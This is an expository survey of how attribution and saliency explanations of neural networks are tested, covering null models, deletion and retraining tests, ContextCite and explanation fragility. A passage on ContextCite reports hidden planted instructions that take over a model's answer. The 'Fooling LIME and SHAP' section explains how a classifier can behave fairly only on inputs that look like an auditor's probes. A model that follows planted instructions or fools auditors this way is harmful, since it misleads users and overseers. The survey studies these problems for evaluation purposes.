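With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Random weights are one way to build a null model. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from partway through training, and each rules out a different mistake. For a chat assistant, the base model it came from could serve as the checkpoint, to test whether instruction tuning contributes to a result. Several of these null models need no retraining and no more compute than one run of the network.

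The paper tests the procedure on probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The last experiment used Pythia-160m, a base model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the later layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. If the results had been compared only with guessing, they would have seemed to come entirely from the model's layers, when much of the information was present in the embeddings.

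The paper acknowledges that beating a null model is still only weak evidence for an explanation. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. Removing either unit alone leaves the output correct, so "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" fit the observations equally well. Comparing the network with random ones would not help to choose between these explanations. Finding out that both units matter requires switching each one on by hand while the input is 0 and watching the output change.

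## Does removing the highlighted words still show whether an explanation is right?

If a model relied on the words that a saliency map highlights, removing them should change its output more than removing other words. Researchers often use this deletion test to show that a new attribution method works. Zafar and colleagues' experiments with untrained classifiers showed that a good deletion score does not mean an explanation reflects anything the model learned. The test could still show which words affect the output, provided that the model's response to the shortened text reflects how it used the full text.

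### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, turned the idea into two scores for language tasks. ERASER is a collection of datasets, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, in which people have marked the snippets that support each answer. Comparing a model's highlights with those marks measures plausibility. The two deletion scores need only the model. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, x∖r the text without them, and m the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

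comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means that removing the highlighted words sharply lowers the probability of the model's prediction. It also has sufficiency near zero, which means that keeping only those words barely changes that probability.

Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if either word is present and 0.5 if both are missing. A map that highlights only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, because "wonderful" keeps the probability at 0.95 when "superb" is removed. Highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.45, but so does highlighting the entire review. The scores are therefore comparable only between maps that highlight the same number of words, and the obvious control is a map that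 highlights that many words at random.

### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Both scores depend on running the model on text or images unlike those it learned from. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter ranks the pixels of every image with an attribution method, replaces the highest-ranked share with a constant value, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network learned from damaged images, a fall in accuracy means the missing pixels carried information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and level of damage.

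An experiment with artificial data, in which only a quarter of the features were informative, showed why retraining matters. It removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy soon fell, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the informative features began to disappear, once 75% of the features were gone.

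ROAR also has problems. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so a correct ranking can look wrong. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that the retrained network is different from the one whose explanations were being tested. They also say that the procedure leaks the correct label, because the removed features are chosen using an explanation of that label and the pattern of gaps can reveal it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry a saliency map is.

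The main obstacle for language models is the amount of training required. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, or 120 in total. This was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. Few developers could repeat even the instruction tuning of a large model 120 times, let alone the first stage of training.

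### One small model, tuned in two ways

Models such as BERT learn by filling in masked words, so their training includes texts with gaps, unlike that of most models that learn by predicting the next token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that sentences with erased words were out of distribution far more often for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b than for the fine-tuned classifier. The difference was even larger when they replaced words with a mask token or a token for unknown words. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, these replacements put at least 93% of the inputs out of distribution for the instruction-tuned version and at most 3.4% for the fine-tuned one. When they left the text unchanged and blocked the model's attention to the words, the figures were 63% to 81% and at most 0.1%.

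A second result also suggests that the damage did less harm on the fine-tuned version. Every way of removing words ranked the attribution methods similarly there, whereas on the instruction-tuned version the crude ways produced conflicting rankings, so the method that appeared best depended on how the experimenter removed the words. The low figure for the fine-tuned version would not show this alone, because fine-tuning could have made the model's probabilities a less reliable sign of broken text.

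Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rewrite the highlighted words instead of deleting them. They fine-tuned a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they mask the 10% of tokens it ranks highest and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the label the classifier considered second most likely. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A better explanation should need fewer masked tokens to change the classifier's answer. With editors built on two Pythia models, the edited sentences were fluent enough that at most 2.6% were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned version on SST-2. With a third editor, built on GPT-J, the figure was 5% to 11%. The rankings of the attribution methods were also largely the same across the three editors.

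The table gives the SST-2 results with the smallest editor, Pythia-1.4B. "Masked" is the average share of tokens masked before the answer changed or masking reached the limit, and "flipped" is the share of answers that changed. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient vector, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. All the methods explained the contrast between the predicted label and the runner-up.

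| Method | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: flipped | Instruction-tuned: masked | Instruction-tuned: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Random choice | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |

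On the fine-tuned version, choosing words by gradient norm flipped three times as many answers as choosing them at random. On the instruction-tuned version it still helped, but much less. The masking percentages make the differences look smaller than they are, because every failure counts as 50%. Integrated gradients did about as well as random choice on the fine-tuned version, but this result may be unfair to the method because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated the integral with five steps. Nguyen found large errors on another model even with 200 steps.

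The results varied by dataset. On longer film reviews (IMDB), gradient times input did best for the instruction-tuned version, with 41.2% masked against 45.4% for random choice. On AG-News, a dataset of news items to be sorted into four topics, no method consistently beat random choice for that version, and with the Pythia-1.4B editor all of them did slightly worse than random. Instruction tuning is not the only reason for the poor result, because the methods had little success with the fine-tuned version either, where the best needed 42.0% masked against 44.0% for random choice.

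This comparison of the two kinds of model is direct but small, covering a single model with about two billion parameters, 200 examples per dataset, and only classification tasks. With 200 examples, a flip rate near 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The editor might also change an answer by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, which would raise a map's score for highlighting words that are convenient to rewrite.

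Even so, the old finding from image research that damaged inputs distort the deletion test also holds for instruction-tuned models. But the distortion was far greater in the instruction-tuned Gemma than in the classifier made from the same base model.

### How many words does a soft deletion keep?

Soft deletion, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, is meant to be gentler. Instead of removing the top-ranked words outright, it keeps or blanks each token at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. If sᵢ is the score of token i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and xᵢ is its embedding, the altered embedding is

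x′ᵢ = eᵢ · xᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 with probability sᵢ and 0 otherwise

The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √[Σ(√pᵥ − √qᵥ)²]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is blank, H₁ the distance when each token stays with probability sᵢ, and H₂ the distance when each token stays with probability 1 − sᵢ. Then

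soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H₁)/H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H₂/H₀

High values are better for both, unlike with the original sufficiency score.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these scores depend heavily on the average size of the attribution scores. The expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the attribution scores sᵢ. A method that assigns higher scores therefore keeps more of the text in that test, which changes the output less, and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which changes the output more. Both effects improve the method's results, whether or not it has found the right words.

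They demonstrated this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients, the plain gradient and similar methods kept about 20. Random scores reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while none of the six established methods compared scored above 0.089. Taken at face value, these results would rank random highlighting above all six.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the tokens:

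(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, keep 37% of the tokens on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53%, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

The next table gives these areas for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged over five datasets. Three datasets involve classification or yes/no questions, and the other two involve answering questions about stories or continuing biographies. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Value zeroing blanks a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from another language model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method,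 combines gradients with the model's attention.

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
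| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

On sufficiency, every method beats random scores on both models, but the top methods are too close together to name a best one. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On Mistral, all the methods score between 0.490 and 0.520, and random scores fall in the middle of that range. On Llama, attention, value zeroing and ReAGent score below random.

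Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage. Scores on BoolQ run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other datasets stay below 1, so BoolQ dominates the average. Over the other four datasets, value zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567) score higher than Grad-ELLM (0.550). A comprehensiveness score above 1 is also odd, because it means that blanking some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. Missing information alone can't easily explain that. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by picking the best-performing number of layers to combine for each dataset and model.

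The ranking of methods changes again with an ordinary deletion test, which removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the answer flips. Value zeroing led on Llama, and attention led on Mistral. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness (0.420), just ahead of attention (0.416), while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input scored below the random baseline.

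Classic attribution methods thus carry some information about instruction-tuned models. On the two datasets with open-ended answers, all the methods beat random scores on sufficiency for both smaller models. But Huang and Chan observed an advantage over random only when the test kept more than about half the tokens. The evidence is weakest for the handful of highlighted words that users usually see. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the top words are in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task at all. They also acknowledge that their correction doesn't solve the original problem, because a text with blank embeddings is still unlike natural text.

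### Removing whole sentences

A document with a few sentences missing may be disjointed, but each remaining sentence is intact. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of sentences, works at this level. If p is the probability of the original answer, and vⱼ is 1 when sentence j is present and 0 when it is missing, the linear model is

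log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The left side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability confined between 0 and 1. The fit uses LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ · Σ|wⱼ| that sets most weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because they found that a statement in an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, even when the document is long. This sparsity is why a few dozen trials can be enough. The weights are the attribution scores.

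They tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require combining several documents, and news summaries. They measured how much the log-probability of a statement dropped when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. To do this, they added up the scores of the sentences that remained after each removal, then calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities.

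With only 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods: gradient norm, attention, similarity in meaning between sentence and statement, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Both models were instruction-tuned and wrote free text, so this evidence is closer to everyday use of a chat assistant than the Gemma experiment is. However, ContextCite learns its weights from the effects of removing sentences, and both measures also test it by removing sentences, so good results show that it predicts those effects well. The trials remove about half the sentences on average, and the results don't show whether the model treats such a shortened document as it treats a complete one.

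An experiment with planted instructions gives more independent evidence, because the experimenters knew the likely cause of the answer in advance, which is rarely possible with ordinary questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in the documents to take over the model's answer, as an attacker might do on a web page. Some of these attacks were handwritten and others came from an optimization procedure. For both kinds, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But an instruction that overrides everything else is easy to identify, so this result doesn't guarantee that ContextCite will succeed when an answer draws on several sentences.

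They also gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it to check its own answers. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the full documents. Its accuracy also improved when it generated new answers from the selected sentences. Both results make the method useful, but a good search engine might produce similar gains by picking relevant sentences, whether or not the model had used them.

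ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and answers. They train one network to estimate whether a prompt and an answer belong together, then use it to train a second network that identifies the influential sentences in the prompt. Prompts with missing sentences can differ from the first network's training data too, so the researchers can optionally send these prompts to the language model and retrain the first network on the new answers. This adapts the first network to incomplete prompts but doesn't change the language model. Rezaee and colleagues describe their results as observational rather than causal.

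### Training a model to expect gaps

If the problem is that a model was never trained on text with gaps, another solution is to include gaps in its training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. RoBERTa's original training masks only about 15% of the tokens, whereas a deletion test masks up to 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning can make a model lose its ability to handle masks. They therefore masked half of each training batch at rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, and left the other half intact to preserve normal performance. The same model can then be used for both predictions and the deletion test, without being retrained for each explanation.

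They also checked whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model. They recorded its internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, and tested statistically whether the activations on texts masked according to an explanation fell within the same range. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar. To deal with redundancy, they recalculated the attribution after every round of masking, so that "wonderful" could move up the ranking once "superb" had been masked. An explanation passed if masking its top tokens hurt performance more than masking random ones.

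The experiments covered nine attribution methods on 16 classification datasets. Methods that work by masking tokens were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients, and they became consistently more faithful once the model had learned to handle masks. Some gradient methods also improved. Because the test now takes little compute, a search procedure can look for the masking order that scores best and use that order as the explanation. These results come from classifiers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suspect the idea would work for any language model with enough capacity, but they did not test it on one that writes text.

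Madsen has since applied the idea to a generative model, Steerling-8B, at the company Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The model learns by reconstructing texts with varying shares of masked tokens and writes by filling in blocks of masks, so a mask is a normal input that stands for missing information. The researchers explain its outputs using integrated gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline, where other models would need an arbitrary one such as zeros. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

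No one has tested whether Steerling-8B's input attributions are more faithful. The four interpretability measures that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report all concern the model's internal concepts, and none compares highlighted input words with random ones. Only the two ends of the path that integrated gradients follow are states that occur in training, though the researchers argue that the whole path now consists of such states. In training, each position holds either a word or a mask, never an embedding 40% of the way between them. A deletion test that replaces whole tokens with masks would avoid this problem and would not require retraining the model.

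## Can the explanation change while the answer stays the same?

Deletion tests check whether the output changes, but researchers can also keep the output fixed and check whether the explanation changes. Four experiments of this kind each changed something different: the input, the numbers that encode it, the model's behavior on artificial data, or the explanation method. Researchers often cite the four results together as proof that explanations are fragile. Because the explanations changed for different reasons, each result has to be assessed separately for generative models.

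### A change too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. They kept only alterations that left an image classifier's label unchanged, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three methods of producing the maps: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Each attack altered the photograph in small steps, in the direction that changed the map fastest, within a strict limit on the change to any pixel. One version lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's center of mass, and a third moved the highlights towards a chosen region. On a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck, and the label remained "trailer truck".

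Random noise of the same size as the attacks also disturbed the maps. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in that group. This figure overstates the visible change, because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a miss and the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The attacks did far more damage, though integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

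A gradient points at right angles to the contours of equal score, just as the steepest way up a hill runs at right angles to the contour lines on a map. If a classifier's decision boundary were a straight line, with parallel contours, the gradient would point the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the boundary is roughly a patchwork of flat pieces that meet at corners, so a small step past a corner can turn the gradient sharply while barely changing the score.

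The function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, has such a corner. Suppose a classifier uses this function as its score and answers "yes" whenever the score is above zero. At (1.00, 1.01) the score is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the credit. At (1.01, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so x₂ gets all the credit. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also flip, but Shapley values don't change.

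For a smooth function, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the gradient never changes. For a weighted sum passed through a curve, f(x) = g(w·x), Ghorbani and colleagues show that moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the gradient by a relative amount of

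ε · Σ|wᵢ| · g″/g′

If w has length 1 and d entries of equal magnitude, Σ|wᵢ| equals √d, which is about 388 for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels. Many invisible changes therefore add up to a large one. In this small model every score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several units with different weights, as at the corner of min(x₁, x₂).

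In text, the nearest equivalent to an invisible change in a photograph is a synonym, since any change to a word is visible. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Sinha and colleagues (2021) that replaced fewer than 10% of the words on average and kept the predicted label. The rank correlation of the scores from integrated gradients and LIME fell by more than 20%. Like the attacks on photographs, this one targeted classifiers, so it doesn't test whether the finding holds for models that write text.

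### Repeating an instruction

Prompts for language models often contain the same information twice, and this repetition can also change the explanation without changing the answer. Suppose the instruction "answer in French" raises the score of a French answer from 0 to 1. With one copy in the prompt, occlusion and Shapley values both give the instruction an attribution of 1. With two identical copies, the answer is still French, but removing just one copy has no effect, so occlusion gives each copy 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5.

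In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied this with small base models, mainly GPT-2, on questions about Wikipedia passages. They divided each prompt into units such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question, then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the units. They compared attributions only when the decoded answer or the most probable next token stayed the same.

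They also proposed a method of their own, RISE, which credits a unit Cᵢ only with information about the output T that the rest of the prompt lacks:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | rest)/Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | rest)

Here *I* is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another when the rest is already known. The paper's motivating example is a walker who hears "turn left" from two people and "turn right" from a third, and turns left. The score is meant to give the first adviser the credit and the second almost none. But the paper's own proof gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, as occlusion does, so neither adviser would get any credit.

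The table shows their main results. "Split" measures how far credit fragments across duplicates, and lower is better.

| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five units | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Removing one unit at a time | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE splits credit least, but attention splits it least in these figures. In a separate breakdown, RISE has a split of only 0.06 to 0.10 and rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.74. In another experiment, with 30 examples, RISE and the method of removing one unit at a time have scores that are identical to the last digit. These numbers can't support a ranking of the methods.

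The attributions did change while the output stayed fixed. For base models, then, the finding that explanations can change without the answer holds in a modified form, in which the edits are visible and redundancy is enough to cause the change. The evidence is thin because it comes from small samples and very small models. Someone auditing a prompt can avoid part of the problem by treating repeated passages as one unit. For example, removing both copies of "answer in French" together lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the instruction gets full credit again.

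### Shifting the scale of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only the numbers that encode an image. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the shift. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b, and m is the shift added to every image, the second network uses

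b′ = b − w·m

so that w·(x + m) + b′ = w·x + b. All later layers receive the same numbers, and the two networks agree on every image.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies by the pixel value, so a pixel of 0 gets no credit. With values from 0 to 1, those pixels are the black background. With values from −1 to 0, they are the white strokes of the digit, and the background can receive credit. Integrated gradients also changed if the baseline was always an image of zeros, but not if it was the darkest value in the data, which moves with the shift. Even with that second baseline, the maps changed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern instead of a constant. They also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to make the map show a picture of their choice.

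The same trick works on GPT-2. The model adds each token's embedding to a second vector that marks its position. If one adds a vector m to every token embedding and subtracts m from every position vector, the sums that enter the first layer stay the same. GPT-2 uses the token embeddings again at the output, where the change adds an equal amount to every token's raw score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gradient times input, however, goes from

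eᵢ · gᵢ to (eᵢ + m) · gᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability being explained. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per embedding, and each token adds only one condition on m, so for a short prompt one can usually choose m to produce any scores one likes.

The finding holds for base models with GPT-2's design, though like most of the original argument, this is a calculation and not an experiment. It doesn't apply to every method. The plain gradient stays the same, and so do integrated gradients when the baseline is a real token's embedding, because that baseline moves with the input. Models that encode position differently would need their own calculation.

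### Rewriting the weights of a language model

A related experiment keeps the input the same and changes the model's weights. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, units that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. A head does this with two sets of weights, for "queries" and "keys", and only their product affects the result. Suppose the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3. Changing them to 20 and 0.3 leaves the product at 6. But the gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the gradients go from 3 and 2 to 0.3 and 20. The head now seems far more important, although the model computes the same function.

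Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied such rescalings to trained models, checked that the outputs were unchanged, and compared how the heads ranked by gradient size before and after. The generative models were the base models GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and TinyLlama, tested on Wikipedia text. With scale factors from 0.125 to 10, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one third for both GPT-2 models and one half for TinyLlama. The most probable next token changed in only one test, at 0.05% of positions in GPT-2-large.

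Developers use such rankings to decide which heads to remove to make a model smaller. Kim also removed the 15% of heads ranked most important, using milder factors of 0.5 to 2. Rankings from different versions of the weights led to models whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by 8.7 points for GPT-2-medium and 18.3 for GPT-2-large. In the most striking case, a classifier of film reviews, the two rankings disagreed on only 4 of the 22 heads to remove, but accuracy was 50.9% with one ranking and 94.8% with the other.

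Such large imbalances seem to be rare in practice. In eight public classifiers, Kim found that factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired weights. But some compression software deliberately rescales weights in this way, so a later step that relies on gradients could end up with an arbitrary ranking. Balancing the paired weights first gave the same ranking for both versions of the weights, as did measuring how much the output changes when a head is removed. A consistent ranking can still be poor, and in some cases removing the heads chosen this way badly damaged the model.

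For base models, then, the finding also holds for explanations that rank a model's internal parts by gradient size. This kind of rewriting does not change saliency maps over the input, because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function the model computes. Kim confirmed this on an image transformer, where the pixel gradients before and after the rewriting had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998.

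### Explanations by training example

Gradients with respect to weights also underlie influence functions, which explain an output by pointing to training examples. For a training example z and a new example x, the estimate is

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, the gradients are taken over the model's weights, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The result approximates how the loss on x would change if z counted slightly more in training. A negative value means that z helps.

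Ghorbani and colleagues attacked these estimates too, on a network that told roses from sunflowers. They made small changes to 200 test images that left the predicted labels unchanged. On average, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had a much smaller effect, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while its most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

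As Kim recounts, Basu and colleagues (2021) found that influence estimates were fragile in deep networks, and Grosse and colleagues (2023) scaled them to large language models by approximating the curvature that H describes. The approximation made the estimates practical to compute, but it doesn't show that they are stable.

The rescaling of queries and keys suggests one way influence estimates could fail. At a minimum of the training loss, H has no exact inverse, because the loss is flat along the direction of the rescaling. With an exact inverse, the influence would stay the same, because the changes in the gradients and in H would cancel. A common remedy is to replace H with H + λI, where λ is a small constant. But λ doesn't rescale with the weights, so two versions of the same model can produce different influences. Methods that drop H and multiply the two gradients have the same weakness.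 Kim did not test influence estimates, so the size of this effect in a language model is an open question. A more direct check is to fine-tune again without the examples that supposedly mattered most and see whether the answer changes.

### A model that behaves well when audited

LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, query a model on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The developer starts with a biased classifier f and a harmless one ψ, and combines them:

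e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

An ordinary classifier trained on real records and altered copies of them is enough to tell the two apart. Real applicants then get biased decisions, while an auditor's explanations mostly describe ψ, the unbiased model that handles the altered copies.

The experiments used records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), US communities and German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The table shows how often the attack displaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature in the explanation when ψ used a single harmless feature, and how often the version built to fool SHAP gave the same answers as f.

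| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same answers as f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME matched f on every test case. To fool SHAP, the developer had to accept answers that differed from f's in up to a quarter of cases. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense in the same setting, where an auditor can query a biased classifier but not inspect it.

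The finding therefore remains untested on generative models, though the attack's main requirement is easy to meet there. Sentences with erased words were often out of distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, so a developer could probably train a filter to recognize them. Removing whole sentences, as ContextCite does, should be harder to detect.

### Different methods, same prediction

Two explanations can differ even when the model and the input stay the same. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the scores, because different methods use different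 scales.

Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position, and sign agreement requires the same sign. They compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on tables of personal data, news texts and photographs.

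Explanation methods disagreed severely on text. For a small network that sorted news items by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This strict measure counts only words in the same position on both lists, so the lists A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C have no rank agreement despite perfect feature agreement. Feature agreement was higher for related methods, at 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

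They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but if a model is trained to produce this agreement, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that either explanation is right.

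The disagreement problem also holds for generative models, where the choice of what to explain adds to it. In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE, even a single method ranked tokens differently when explaining a raw score than when explaining a log-probability. Methods can also disagree sharply about which parts of a prompt matter. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, removing one unit at a time gave the question 92% of the credit, while a light version of RISE gave it almost none. Both results make sense, because a model can't answer a question it hasn't received, but RISE gives no credit for anything the model can recover from the rest of the prompt.

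### A faulty explanation or a changed computation?

A model may give the same answer to two inputs for different reasons, and then a faithful explanation should change. Ju and colleagues argue that attacks on explanations often overlook this. With two labels, even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time, so an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. In one of their experiments, a BERT model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a text kept its original answer in 64% of cases when they deleted the question. The model can't have used the question to reach those answers the second time.

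Ghorbani and colleagues accept this point about their own attack. They write that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the fragility lies in the network. The same happens at the corner of min(x₁, x₂). The map can still cause harm, because a doctor who uses one to decide where to take a biopsy will probably assume that it would look much the same on an almost identical scan.

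The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to hold the function fixed for every possible input, as Kindermans and colleagues and Kim did. If the attribution scores still change, the cause must be the method or the way the numbers are written down. This test can't be used when the input itself changes, but an experimenter can then intervene on both versions of the input. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.005 raises the function's output by 0.005 at (1.00, 1.01) but has no effect at (1.01, 1.00), so the change in the gradient was correct.

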